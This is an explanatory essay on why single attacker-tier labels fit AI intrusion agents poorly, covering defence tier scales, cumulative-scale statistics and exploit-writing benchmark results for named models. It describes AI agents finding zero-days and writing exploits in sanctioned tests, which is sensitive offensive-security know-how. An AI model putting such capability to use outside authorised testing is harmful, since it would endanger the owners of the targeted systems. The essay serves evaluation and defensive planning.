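# Uneven AI hacking skills and single-scale attacker tiers

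## Attacker tiers and AI intrusion agents

Security testers and military planners use attacker tiers to rank the people and organisations that break into computer systems. The bottom tier covers amateurs with borrowed tools, and the top tier covers the few states that can spend billions of dollars and years of work on breaking into a target. Planners designed these scales for human attackers, but companies and governments now also test intrusion agents, which are AI models equipped with tools and a control program to break into systems with little or no human help. The obvious shortcut is to give each agent a single tier on the same scale, such as "tier IV".

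An agent with uneven skills is hard to place on a single scale of attacker tiers, as a hypothetical case shows. A company runs an agent on a copy of its own network. Overnight, for a few hundred dollars of computing time, the agent reads the code of a file-transfer program, finds a flaw unknown to the program's maker, and writes working code that takes over the server. Companies pay specialists well for such work. But the agent does badly at getting from the server to the rest of the network. It retries a password that has already failed twenty times, searches the same machines again, and sets off an alarm that a junior tester would have avoided. After a full day it still controls only one machine. The agent performed like a well-funded professional team on the first night and like a beginner the next day.

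### The stages of an intrusion

The flaw in the example is a vulnerability, a weakness in a system's security. The working code that uses it is an exploit. The flaw is also a zero-day, because the system's maker does not yet know about it and so has had zero days to fix it. Intruders often do not need a zero-day, since many organisations are slow to install fixes for publicly known flaws.

The best-known list of the stages of an intrusion is the Cyber Kill Chain, from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. It has seven stages. The attacker studies the target, pairs an exploit with a program to run once it succeeds, delivers the package, for example by e-mail, and triggers the exploit. The attacker then installs something that will survive a restart, opens a channel for sending commands, and carries out the operation's goal, such as copying files or wrecking machines. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue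 maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, divides the later stages much more finely. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) points out that both are retrospective, because they describe what past intruders did, and that AI developers who want to say in advance which attacker they fear need something else.

Post-exploitation is everything an intruder does after gaining a first foothold, including gathering credentials, gaining privileges and moving to other machines. In a large organisation this can be most of the work, because the first machine an intruder reaches rarely holds what they came for. The conditions also differ from those of earlier stages. A researcher can look for a vulnerability on a private copy of the software, where failed attempts only take up time. Defenders watch a live network, so one clumsy step there can end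 the operation. There is no strong reason to expect the two kinds of work to require the same abilities.

Organisations test their defences by hiring or training a red team, a group of people with permission to attack a system. Red teams often work on a cyber range, an isolated network where they can try attacks and measure the results without harming anyone. Testing an AI agent also involves a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The agent that lost its way in the example might have kept better track of failed passwords if the same model had run in a different harness, so a grade always applies to the model and harness together.

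### The Defense Science Board's six tiers

The phrase "tier IV team" refers to a scale from *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Board's 24-member task force spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings. It sorted attackers into three levels with two tiers each. Attackers in tiers I and II mainly use known vulnerabilities, those in tiers III and IV can discover new ones, and those in tiers V and VI can create vulnerabilities in systems that had none, which takes billions of dollars and years of effort.

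The full definitions contain a good deal besides technical skill:

| Tier | Technical ability | What else the definition contains |
|---|---|---|
| I | Runs code, delivery methods and plans that others made | A wish to brag, as much as to do damage |
| II | Builds its own tools from publicly known vulnerabilities | More experience; a specific aim, such as stealing financial data |
| III | Discovers and uses unknown malicious code; hides it deep in the operating system | A criminal trade: stealing data from executives and selling it on |
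| IV | Discovers new vulnerabilities and develops exploits | Organised, well-funded teams of professionals, criminal or state |
| V | Plants vulnerabilities in products during design, manufacture or supply | A state, with influence over industry |
| VI | Combines cyber operations with all other military and intelligence means | A state, with the money and people to run many such operations at once |

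The Board describes two of the five steps between attacker tiers as largely a matter of scale. It calls scale a major distinction between tiers III and IV, since tier IV attackers work in larger and better organised teams. Scale is also a main difference between tiers V and VI. Tier VI methods might succeed against nearly any target given enough time, so tier VI actors are distinguished by having the funding, people and equipment to run many operations at once. The step from tier IV to tier V is partly technical, but it also requires access to a factory or supply chain.

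The Board's example of a high-tier operation combined advanced engineering with physical access. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters with a Soviet device inside reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. The device replaced a support bar, looked the same from outside, and transmitted nearly every keystroke to a listening post nearby. Its integrated circuits used design technology that the National Security Agency's engineers had never seen, and a team of about 25 of them worked six days a week, with X-rays, to find the modification. But the operation also needed free access to the typewriters at customs checkpoints, which software skill could not have provided. The Board puts ordinary phishing (malicious code in an e-mail from a stranger) in tier I, a version that seems to come from an acquaintance in tier II, and the Flame virus, which it thought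 had probably required a well-funded professional team, in tier IV.

The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. In one passage, the Board says attackers in its middle class build their own tools for known vulnerabilities and also discover new vulnerabilities. But it defines tier II, which is in the bottom class, as attackers who build tools for known vulnerabilities. This small inconsistency matters for AI agents because writing an exploit for a published flaw and finding an unpublished one are separate tasks, and an agent may be much better at one than the other.

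The Defense Science Board also cautions that a strong attacker uses the simplest method that will work and hides among the mass of low-level activity to avoid exposing its best techniques. States can lend advanced capabilities to criminal groups that act as proxies, and low-tier attackers can pick up sophisticated tools that others have built and exposed. It is therefore hard to infer an attacker's tier from a single attack, especially when the target is weak. The Board reports that Pentagon red teams "invariably" got into Pentagon networks with tier I and II methods. An AI agent that breaks into a network of that quality has shown only that it is at least at the bottom of the scale.

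### RAND's levels and the STIX vocabulary

Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published a later scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft. Unlike the Board's tiers, which grade actors, its five levels of operational capacity grade operations. The first level is an amateur attempt with a few days of work and a budget of up to $1,000. The second is a professional but opportunistic effort, comparable to one capable individual with several weeks and up to $10,000. The third covers crime syndicates and insiders, and is comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The fourth is a standard operation by a leading state institution, with about a hundred people from a range of professions, a year and up to $10 million. The fifth is a top-priority operation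 by one of the most capable states, with about a thousand people, years of time and up to $1 billion.

This scale is the most explicit about what it combines, since its definitions include people, time, money and existing infrastructure. It also avoids one of the difficulties with the Board's scale, because the same state agency can run a fourth-level operation against one company and a fifth-level one against another. But its units are awkward for an AI agent. A budget of $10,000 once paid for a few weeks of one person's attention. Spent on computing time, it may pay for a very large number of attempts to find a vulnerability, but no experience in running informants.

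STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging machine-readable descriptions of threats between organisations, defines seven levels of attacker sophistication. From lowest to highest, they are "none" (an average computer user running tools without understanding them), "minimal" (known tools and scripts), "intermediate" (skilled use of existing toolkits), "advanced" (own tools, built from known vulnerabilities), "expert" (finding and using unknown malicious code), "innovator" (professional teams who discover zero-days) and "strategic" (states that plant vulnerabilities through the supply chain).

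STIX's descriptions of "expert", "innovator" and "strategic" repeat the Board's definitions of tiers III, IV and V almost word for word, so agreement between the two scales is not independent evidence that attackers come in these grades. The borrowed wording also mixes skill with funding and organisation. An "innovator" is well funded and organised, and a "strategic" attacker is a state, even though STIX has a separate field for resources, with values from a lone individual up to a government, which should leave sophistication as a measure of skill alone. An AI agent that finds zero-days by itself meets half of the definition of "innovator", and the standard has no rule for classifying an attacker that meets only part of a definition.

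### Adversary levels in American defence testing

The Pentagon has used more than one scale of its own. Garstka (2024), then director of the cyber warfare directorate in the Pentagon's acquisition office, showed four tiers on a single slide in *Model-Driven Wargaming and Cyber Risk to Mission Assessment*. A tier I adversary is "nascent", with little or no organised capability. Tier II, "limited", uses publicly available tools against easily reached networks. Tier III, "moderate", uses customised malware, takes care to hide its operations, gets into more isolated networks and can briefly disrupt critical infrastructure. Tier IV, "advanced", can run long and complex operations that combine several intelligence disciplines.

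Next to these definitions, the slide shows a pyramid much like the Board's, but with the six tiers merged into four. Attackers in the bottom tier spend tens of dollars and use known vulnerabilities. Those in tier III spend millions to discover unknown vulnerabilities, and those in tier IV spend billions to create vulnerabilities. Tier IV on this slide therefore roughly matches the Board's tiers V and VI, so a person who describes an agent as "equivalent to a tier IV team" needs to specify which scale they are using.

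The slide's pyramid and its written definitions also put the agent in the example in different tiers. In the pyramid, it is in tier III because it found an unknown vulnerability. The written definitions do not mention unknown vulnerabilities. An attacker's tier depends instead on how far it gets into protected networks and how long it stays there, so an agent stuck on its first machine is in tier II at best. For a human organisation, the pyramid and the definitions would usually have given the same tier, which is presumably why nobody needed to choose between them.

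More recent guidance on testing systems during development takes a different approach, in which analysts grade an adversary separately for each kind of attack and never have to combine the grades. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) presents the Pentagon's new guidebook on the subject, using an invented system for dispatching emergency vehicles as an example. In an extract from the Air Force's method, the analysts give each route into the system two ratings from 1 to 5, a feasibility rating for how feasible an attack is and a threat rating for how skilled the adversary is at that kind of attack. The vehicle's internal data network gets a 4 for feasibility and a 5 for threat, and two routes through suppliers get a 5 for both. For the USB ports on the terminals, the threat rating is 4 because the adversary is good at carrying malicious code across on removable media, but feasibility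 is only 1 because the ports have been switched off and filled with epoxy.

The binding rules are in *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) that has been in force since 25 February 2026. Testers must use representative threat tactics, techniques and procedures against a system's defences, with the intent of disrupting its mission, and must draw on current threat intelligence and earlier test results. The team must be independent of the system's developers and hold the required qualifications. The test environment must be realistic, including poor connections and ordinary data traffic.

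Testers call a red team "threat-representative" when it meets requirements like these and behaves as a named class of real adversary would. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, the department's instruction on its own red teams similarly defines them as multidisciplinary groups with authority to emulate a potential adversary's attack capabilities. A red team that represents a patient foreign intelligence service therefore needs to be patient as well as have the right exploits.

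Human red teams have struggled for years to imitate nation-state attackers. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, warned in its *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal year 2019 that the gap between its red teams and these attackers was widening, and that an incomplete portrayal of the threat could leave network owners falsely confident. In 2021 DOT&E explained that exercises of one or two weeks are too short for the slow, quiet reconnaissance of an advanced adversary. It funded longer operations at six military commands, but planners and operators were so scarce that the work was more part-time than persistent. A year later DOT&E still blamed shortages of staff and resources for limiting how well it could portray nation-states.

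The shortage helps explain the appeal of AI agents as test attackers, since an agent can stay on a network for months without taking anyone away from other work. That is of little use if the agent makes no progress. Even a competent agent would represent only part of what a state does. According to the Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), which sets out a wargame for finding cyber risks early, a full-scale conflict with a nation-state can be expected to bring attacks by insiders and through the supply chain, the network and radio receivers.

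### What a tester wants from the label

A tester who hears that an agent is equivalent to a tier IV team wants to know which defences would hold against it, and the Defense Science Board built its tiers for that kind of decision. In the memo that opens the report, the Board's chairman, Paul Kaminski, described a strategy of strengthening defences against known vulnerabilities, making it more expensive for attackers to introduce new ones, and deterring the most sophisticated actors. The task force considered it neither feasible nor affordable to protect every military system against the top tiers. A planner who knows an attacker's tier can decide whether to patch, redesign or rely on the threat of retaliation. RAND's scale has the same purpose but is stricter, because it matches each of its five levels of attacker capacity to a security level. A company at security level 3 should be able to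 stop most third-level operations.

A defender facing what the Board calls a tier IV attacker can expect roughly the following behavior. Installing every published patch will not keep the attacker out, because it can bring a vulnerability of its own. Once inside, it will look for credentials and move towards whatever is valuable. Dividing the network into zones will slow it down but may not stop it. It will try to avoid setting off alarms, and if it is removed, it will return by another route. A defender who expects this will spend money on monitoring, separation between zones and recovery drills.

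Only the first of these predictions comes true for the agent in the example. Zones and alarms that would only delay a professional team stop the agent, so a company that labels it "tier IV" would distrust defences that work. Calling it tier I would be worse, because the company would conclude that up-to-date software is enough protection, and the agent would break into the file-transfer server on the first night. If that server stores the customers' files, it hardly matters that the agent gets no further. A single grade could give the right forecast only if attackers who are good at the hard parts of an intrusion are also good at the easy ones. That is a reasonable guess about an intelligence service, but somebody has to check it for an AI agent.

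It is unclear whether any government body has placed an AI agent on one of these scales, and a defence ministry that had done so might well keep the result secret. The scales offer little guidance, since their definitions are about practitioners, criminals and states. AI developers do use attacker classes in public, but mostly to describe the people a model might help. Zhang cites Anthropic's statement of February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could assist "moderately-resourced state programs" in developing weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic was describing possible users of the model for weapons development, and did not assign the model itself a tier as an intruder.

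## What a single tier label claims

A tester who calls an agent "equivalent to a tier IV team" relies on an argument that the published scales leave mostly unstated. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Attackers fall into an order, from weakest to strongest.
2. An attacker with the skills of a high tier also has the skills of every lower tier.
3. Two attackers in the same tier threaten the same defences.
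4. A few tests are therefore enough to place an attacker.

Most of what a tier label claims depends on the second premise. If it holds, all the attackers in a tier have the same skills, so the same defences should stop them, and a tester who sees an attacker pass a hard test can assume it would pass the easier ones. The premise fails for an attacker with a jagged profile. A capability profile scores several skills separately, without combining the scores, and it is jagged if the scores lie at very different human levels. The agent that took over a file-transfer server overnight and then spent a day stuck on it has a jagged profile.

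The Defense Science Board remarked that strong attackers prefer the simplest method that works. This comes close to the second premise, since attackers could hardly choose simple methods they hadn't mastered. The only exceptions the Board allowed were weak attackers with borrowed tools. Its comments on the tiers do not consider a strong attacker who lacks a weak attacker's skills.

### Skills that accumulate

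The second premise has a well-studied mathematical form called a cumulative scale, or Guttman scale, on which anyone who passes a harder item also passes every easier one. *Mokken Scale Analysis* (Van Schuur, 2003) gives an invented example with 100 citizens and six political activities, from voting for a sheriff (50 people do it) to running for office (2 people do). Six yes-or-no answers could produce 64 patterns, but only seven occur in the data, so a citizen's total shows exactly which activities they take part in. Someone whose total is four, for example, votes in all three kinds of election and goes to party meetings, but does not campaign or run for office.

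Another made-up example applies this to attackers. Five human teams and one agent are tested on five skills, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The skills are in an assumed order, from easiest to hardest for people.

| Attacker | Runs known tools | Moves between machines | Recovers from a failed step | Writes an exploit for a published flaw | Finds an unknown flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
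| Team A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Team B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Team C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Team D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Team E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The five teams fit a cumulative scale perfectly, because each can do everything the team above it in the table can do, plus one more thing. The agent doesn't fit this scale. It has the same total as Team C, but Team C can move through a network and recover from a failed step, while the agent can write exploits and find unknown flaws. Since each can do things the other can't, ranking them requires first deciding how much each skill is worth, which depends on the target.

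Ranking attackers by money would avoid the difficulty, because any two budgets can be compared. The Board did this in part by attaching a nominal investment to each tier. But it is unclear which cost to count for an agent. The night's computing time costs a few hundred dollars, while training the model may have cost its developer far more. Price was already a doubtful guide to skill in 2013, when the Board reported that attack toolkits costing $40 to $4,000 let almost anyone exploit a known flaw that the victim had not fixed.

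The third premise is no better. Suppose a company has installed every published fix but has an undivided, unmonitored network behind its outer defences. Team C cannot get in because it depends on tools for known flaws. The agent gets in through a new flaw but stays on one machine. At a second company, which is slow to install fixes, Team C takes over the whole network and the agent again takes over one server. Installing fixes promptly would stop Team C but not the agent, and dividing the network into zones would do little against an agent that cannot spread through an undivided one.

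The Board relied on deterrence against the top tiers because the only attackers at that level were a few states with a lot to lose, and because it was confident that the United States could identify the source of an attack serious enough to threaten the country. It also warned that terrorist organisations and lone attackers would not be deterred. If a lone attacker rented an agent with one top-tier skill, a planner who therefore placed them in the top tier would rely on threats of retaliation against someone with little to lose.

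### How few tests are enough

A cumulative scale reduces the number of tests needed. Five skills allow only six patterns, including having no skills, and a tester can identify the right one with three tests by starting with the middle skill and halving the remaining possibilities each time. Van Schuur describes a more refined version from education, in which a computer chooses each question to suit the student and needs fewer questions for the same precision. Without the assumption that skills accumulate, five skills allow 32 patterns, and the tester has to run all five tests. With twenty skills, a cumulative scale allows 21 patterns, compared with more than a million without that assumption.

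The short procedure gives a bad answer for the agent. The agent fails the third skill, so the tester tries the second, which it also fails, and then the first, which it passes. The tester therefore places it with Team A, the weakest. A second tester starts with the hardest skill to save even more time. The agent finds an unknown flaw, so this tester places it with Team E, the strongest. Both testers ran their tests correctly and have no reason to suspect their results.

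### A good scale and a bad fit

Real groups of people rarely fit a cumulative scale perfectly, so researchers measure how close they come. The oldest measure is the coefficient of reproducibility, which is 1 minus the fraction of results that do not fit the cumulative pattern. As Linacre (2000) explains in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, the customary benchmark is 0.90, which goes back to Guttman.

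Changing two of the agent's results would make its pattern perfect, so it contributes two errors among the table's 30 results. The coefficient is therefore 1 − 2/30, or 0.93. A researcher who relied on the benchmark would accept the scale, even though the agent doesn't fit it on two of its five skills.

With errors counted this way, no result from the agent could have pushed the coefficient below the benchmark. Any set of five results can be turned into all passes or all failures with at most two changes, so one attacker can add at most two errors. With a hundred perfectly fitting teams instead of five, the coefficient would be 1 − 2/505, or 0.996, even though the scale would still fail for the agent.

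The very wide range of ability among attackers is another reason to expect a high coefficient. In simulations, Linacre found that the coefficient depends on how widely people differ in ability, and hardly at all on the number of people or the length of the test. Reaching 0.90 requires a wide spread, and attacker scales run from amateurs who want to brag to the intelligence services of major states.

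Researchers also disagree about how to count errors. Guttman arranged the rows and columns of his tables to keep errors as low as possible, while a later convention in statistical software assigns the same pattern of results to everyone with the same total. Under that convention, the agent's total of 3 means its results are compared with Team C's, so four of its five results are errors and the coefficient falls to 0.87, below the benchmark. With the lower count, the agent is equally close to the weakest team and the strongest. It would match Team A if its two hardest passes were failures, and Team E if its two failures were passes. Its results differ most from those of Team C, which has the same total.

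Correlations would not settle whether the skills accumulate, either. The answers of Van Schuur's invented citizens form a perfect cumulative scale, yet when he ran a standard analysis of correlations on them, it split the activities into two groups, the three common ones and the three rare ones. A researcher who looked only at the correlations might have concluded that voting and party work required separate traits. Similarly, attackers could still fit a cumulative scale even if exploit writing and network movement formed separate clusters, so the tester has to look at each attacker's pattern of skills.

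### Person-fit statistics

A person-fit statistic measures how far a test-taker's pattern of passes and failures departs from the one the scale predicts for their total score. A simple version counts the pairs of skills in which the test-taker passes the harder one and fails the easier one. The agent has four such pairs, because it fails two skills (moving and recovering) that are both easier than two it passes (exploit writing and flaw finding). The maximum for three passes out of five is six pairs, so the agent scores 4/6, or 0.67, where 0 is a perfect fit and 1 is the worst possible. All five human teams score 0.

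Four pairs might still be bad luck. To check, a tester needs a model that allows for chance, and the best-known is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. In its simplest form, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ passes an item of difficulty δ is

e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

When a test-taker's ability equals a skill's difficulty, the probability of a pass is one half. Suppose the odds of passing each skill in the table are a third of the odds of passing the one before. Among test-takers who pass exactly three skills, about 60% would have Team C's pattern and fewer than 1% would have the agent's. About 2% would have a pattern at least as unlikely as the agent's. These percentages are the same for weak and strong test-takers, because ability cancels out once the number of passes is fixed.

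A result with a 2% probability of arising by chance is suspicious, but a laboratory that tested fifty agents should expect about one such result. Van Schuur divides researchers into those who treat departures from a cumulative scale as random noise and those who look for a further dimension to explain them. A tester can usually find out which explanation is right for an agent by running the tests again. If the agent fails the same two easy skills in nearly every run, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

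The repeats need some variety, however. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that the usual models of testing treat errors as noise unrelated to ability. They consider this assumption somewhat reasonable for people but systematically false for current AI systems. A model's results can shift with the wording of a task, its settings and the surrounding context. An agent that has a skill may still fail all twenty runs if they use the same unhelpful instructions. A tester should therefore change the wording and try another harness before calling the agent weak at moving between machines.

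Surprising passes also need checking. Jo and Wilson describe statistical models that include a "guess" probability, the chance that a test-taker without the required skills passes an item, and a "slip" probability, the chance that one with those skills fails it. An agent might write an exploit for a published flaw because its training data included someone else's exploit for that flaw. Its pass would then be a guess, and its skill profile would be less uneven than it looks.

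If the misfit survives these checks, the agent's total is a poor description of the agent. The statistic does not provide a better tier, so the tester has to go back to the separate skills.

### Why human teams come close

Human teams tend to fit the second premise. People usually learn to run other people's tools before they write their own. An employer that can afford exploit writers can usually also afford people who can move through a network undetected, and it can hire someone to fill a skill gap it notices.

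Governments can also buy several skills at once. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (Guerrero-Saade, 2018; APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a capable and determined attacker) describes companies such as Hacking Team and NSO Group, which supplied state customers with spying software, operator training and servers to manage what they collected. Some packages included a subscription to zero-day exploits. Embarrassment can also make uneven teams less common. Investigators have traced careless state teams back to government premises, after which the institution may lose its hacking mandate, which removes the team, or receive a larger budget to prevent another failure, which the team could use to improve its weaker skills.

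None of this has to happen to an AI model. Some of the models that Jo and Wilson review come from tutoring software and treat certain skills as prerequisites for others, as addition is for multiplication. The second premise treats all the skills of intrusion as one chain of prerequisites. People may learn the skills in that order, but finding a flaw in a program's code doesn't logically require knowing how to move quietly between machines. An AI model that learns from large amounts of text and code can acquire these two skills in either order, or acquire only one.

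Models may also improve faster at skills where training gives quick feedback. A training program can check within seconds whether an exploit works, but the consequences of a noisy search on a monitored network may appear hours later or never. This is a conjecture about causes, and it does not establish that any particular agent has uneven skills.

An operator can run a thousand copies of the same agent, but all of them will have the same skill gap, whereas a human team that grows to a thousand people will almost certainly recruit somebody who can do what the founders could not.

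### The need for a human yardstick

Whether a profile is jagged depends on how its scores compare with those of people, and raw success rates do not provide that comparison. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the tasks in a test of flaw finding and 20% of those in a test of movement between machines. The entire gap could come from the choice of tasks. Under the Rasch model, an agent with the same ability in both areas (θ = 0) would get these scores if the flaw-finding tasks had a difficulty of −1.39 and the movement tasks had a difficulty of 1.39.

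It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat uneven skills as even. An agent that solves half the tasks in each test has very uneven skills if the movement tasks were exercises for beginners and the flaw-finding tasks defeat most professionals.

Testers can fix this by giving both tests to people and converting each score into a human level, such as that of a professional with five years' experience. The people have to come from the same population. If specialists set the standard for flaw finding and students set it for movement, the agent will look worse at flaw finding and better at movement because of whom the testers recruited. Differences in time limits and the number of attempts can also skew the comparison, since an agent may try hundreds of times while a person tries three times. Every skill in the profile needs its own human results. Without them, the tester cannot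 tell whether a low score means a weak agent or a hard test.

Even within a single skill, the percentage of correct answers can be an ambiguous measure of ability. Jo and Wilson point out that two models with the same percentage can receive different ability estimates, because some questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones better than others do.

A scale based on what people find difficult can put tasks in the wrong order for agents. Van Schuur discusses models in which the order of difficulty differs between test-takers, and he notes that such a test no longer measures everyone in the same way. For the invented agent, finding flaws is easier than movement, the reverse of the order for the human teams. If most attackers were agents like it, testers would put movement at the top of the scale, and Team C would have the jagged profile. Defenders use the human order because they built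 their tiers, budgets and habits around human attackers.

### Uneven human attackers

Critics of attacker rankings pointed out years ago that human attackers are uneven too. Ben Buchanan argued in *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* (Belfer Center, 2017) that "sophisticated" had become an almost meaningless compliment. The security company Kaspersky had used it for Equation, a group that was probably part of the US National Security Agency and could hide malicious code in hard drives' built-in software, where it survived a complete wipe. The British telecommunications company TalkTalk used it for one of several intrusions it suffered in 2015. In at least one of those intrusions, the attackers used a well-known technique that basic precautions would have blocked, and police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. Victims have good reasons to exaggerate an attacker's skill,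 since a brilliant attacker excuses poor defences and supports an insurance claim.

Buchanan in effect proposed a capability profile. He took six components from David Aitel, a former National Security Agency operator: where the tools come from, how the attackers use them, how they communicate over the network, how thoroughly they test, how well their code resists removal, and how well they keep their operations secret. He added speed, mistakes and the scope of the mission.

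Well-known attacks look uneven on this profile. The operators of Stuxnet, the worm that destroyed centrifuges while hiding the damage from the people running them, reportedly had an extensive test facility but weaker operational secrecy. The attackers who struck the Sands casino company in 2014 wiped many computers, but their destructive code spread less than it might have because they understood the network poorly. They are a fairly close human parallel to the agent stuck on its first machine.

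Guerrero-Saade reached a similar conclusion from his work tracking attackers. He wanted researchers to replace the rank of "sophisticated" with a list of an attacker's strengths and weaknesses. State teams that do everything themselves are often weak, he wrote, because most have no capable developers and depend on off-the-shelf malware, old exploits and deceptive emails. Teams that buy better tools can lose them when budgets shrink, so they may move down the tiers as well as up. The Dukes, a group active from 2011, built a series of tools with overlapping functions in several programming languages, and later tools were not always more complex than earlier ones.

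These examples weaken the second premise for people as well as for AI. That hardly supports tier labels, since a scale that describes human attackers badly probably won't describe an agent well. But human attackers are sometimes uneven by choice. Buchanan argues that even the most capable states save their best techniques for the hardest targets, and researchers believe Equation used its hard-drive technique only five times. An attacker that uses a crude method may therefore have a better one in reserve. Guerrero-Saade notes that unskilled attackers borrow code because they have nothing better, and cunning ones borrow it to hide among them, so a defender who sees borrowed code may be dealing with either. The agent that retries a failed password twenty times, by contrast, is probably not choosing to hold back a better technique.

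Human organisations also cover their members' weaknesses. Guerrero-Saade's best example is the Lamberts, which he considered the most careful group discovered so far. Its tools seem to come from at least two development teams with different habits, and he suggests that the best developers may only develop, while the best operators only operate and other specialists choose the targets. Each of these people might have skills as uneven as the agent's, but the tier describes the organisation that combines them.

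The shape of an agent's skill profile therefore differs from a human attacker's only in degree. Individual specialists in a team like the Lamberts may be just as uneven, and so may a state team with bought zero-days and careless operators. The way gaps close differs in kind. A human organisation fills a gap by hiring or buying, which does nothing for a rival with the same gap. An agent's gap is present in every copy until somebody improves the model or the harness, or a person takes over the difficult part. Defenders can rely on that gap for longer than on a human team's, but a new model version could close it for every operator at once.

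## Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits

In one night, the agent in the file-transfer example noticed a flaw, judged that it was real, triggered it, and used the resulting fault to take control of the server. Many security specialists do only one of these four jobs, and an agent can be good at one and bad at another.

The jobs also carry very different prestige. The Defense Science Board ranks discovery (tier IV) well above building tools for known flaws (tier II). None of its tiers includes triage, the work of separating real flaws from false alarms, although companies pay professionals to do it. Triggering a known flaw carries little prestige. Lee and Brumley (2026) note in *ExploitBench* that a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of random inputs, can do it. They add that a crash is a low bar for vulnerability researchers, for whom the hard part is getting from the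 crash to control.

One recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, the reverse of the Board's order. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws the model had found, and all 112 were real. Yet Opus 4.6 turned the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. It had a tier IV skill but nearly always failed at what looks like a tier II one, though the comparison is a little unfair because a tier II attacker would pick an easier target than Firefox.

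### Where models stop on the way to an exploit

ExploitBench measures only exploit writing. Lee and Brumley collected 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs. They gave each agent the source code, a short description of the flaw and the V8 developers' fix. The agent had to attack a normal build of V8 with its defences switched on. Having the fix makes the start easy because, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues put it in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), a published fix is a roadmap to the flaw.

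Sixteen automatic checks track the agent's progress through five stages. (The paper calls these stages tiers, numbered from 5 down to 1, but they are unrelated to attacker tiers.) The agent's input must first reach the faulty code and then trigger the flaw. The agent must then gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off region meant to contain the damage from such flaws, before reaching memory outside it and finally running code of its own choosing. The checks use secret values that change between rounds, so an agent can't earn credit by claiming success or copying memory addresses from an old exploit. Agents submitted 429 attempts with such fixed addresses, and none earned credit.

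Every model used the same simple harness and had three attempts at each flaw. An attempt could last up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws each model's best results reached each stage.

| Model | Triggers the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Memory outside the sandbox | Runs its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
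| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the models publicly available at the time, only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, and only on two flaws. With OpenAI's own harness, it also used one flaw to run its own code. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, got past the sandbox on about half of the flaws. More turns would probably not have helped the other models, because their failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. The public models made no progress on flaws in the compiler that translates JavaScript into machine code as it runs, but Mythos Preview exploited some of them.

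Within this one skill, the results come fairly close to a cumulative scale. No model did better at a later stage than at an earlier one, partly because each stage normally depends on the one before. But the ranking of a few models still changes between stages. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on more flaws than GPT-5.5 did, but never escaped the sandbox.

The independence of the Mythos Preview figures is less clear. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits for using its models and had no involvement in the measurements. But *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic staff, says that the company ran all the trials of Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. The safest reading is that Anthropic ran the tests and academics checked the results. Secondhand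 summaries can also be inaccurate. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, credits GPT-5.5 with getting past the sandbox on around half of the flaws, but Lee and Brumley report that it did so on two.

### A wider set of targets

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, covers more software and starts the agent further along. It contains 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The agent receives an input that already triggers the flaw. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit and read a secret file that the agent could not otherwise open.

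In the main runs, with standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54, and no other model on more than 15. Wang and colleagues then switched the defences back on, including V8's sandbox and the random placement of programs in memory, and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45, GPT-5.5 on 21, GPT-5.4 on 3, and the other models on none. The best model therefore wrote working exploits for about 17% of the flaws with the defences off, and for about 5% with the defences that real attackers usually face.

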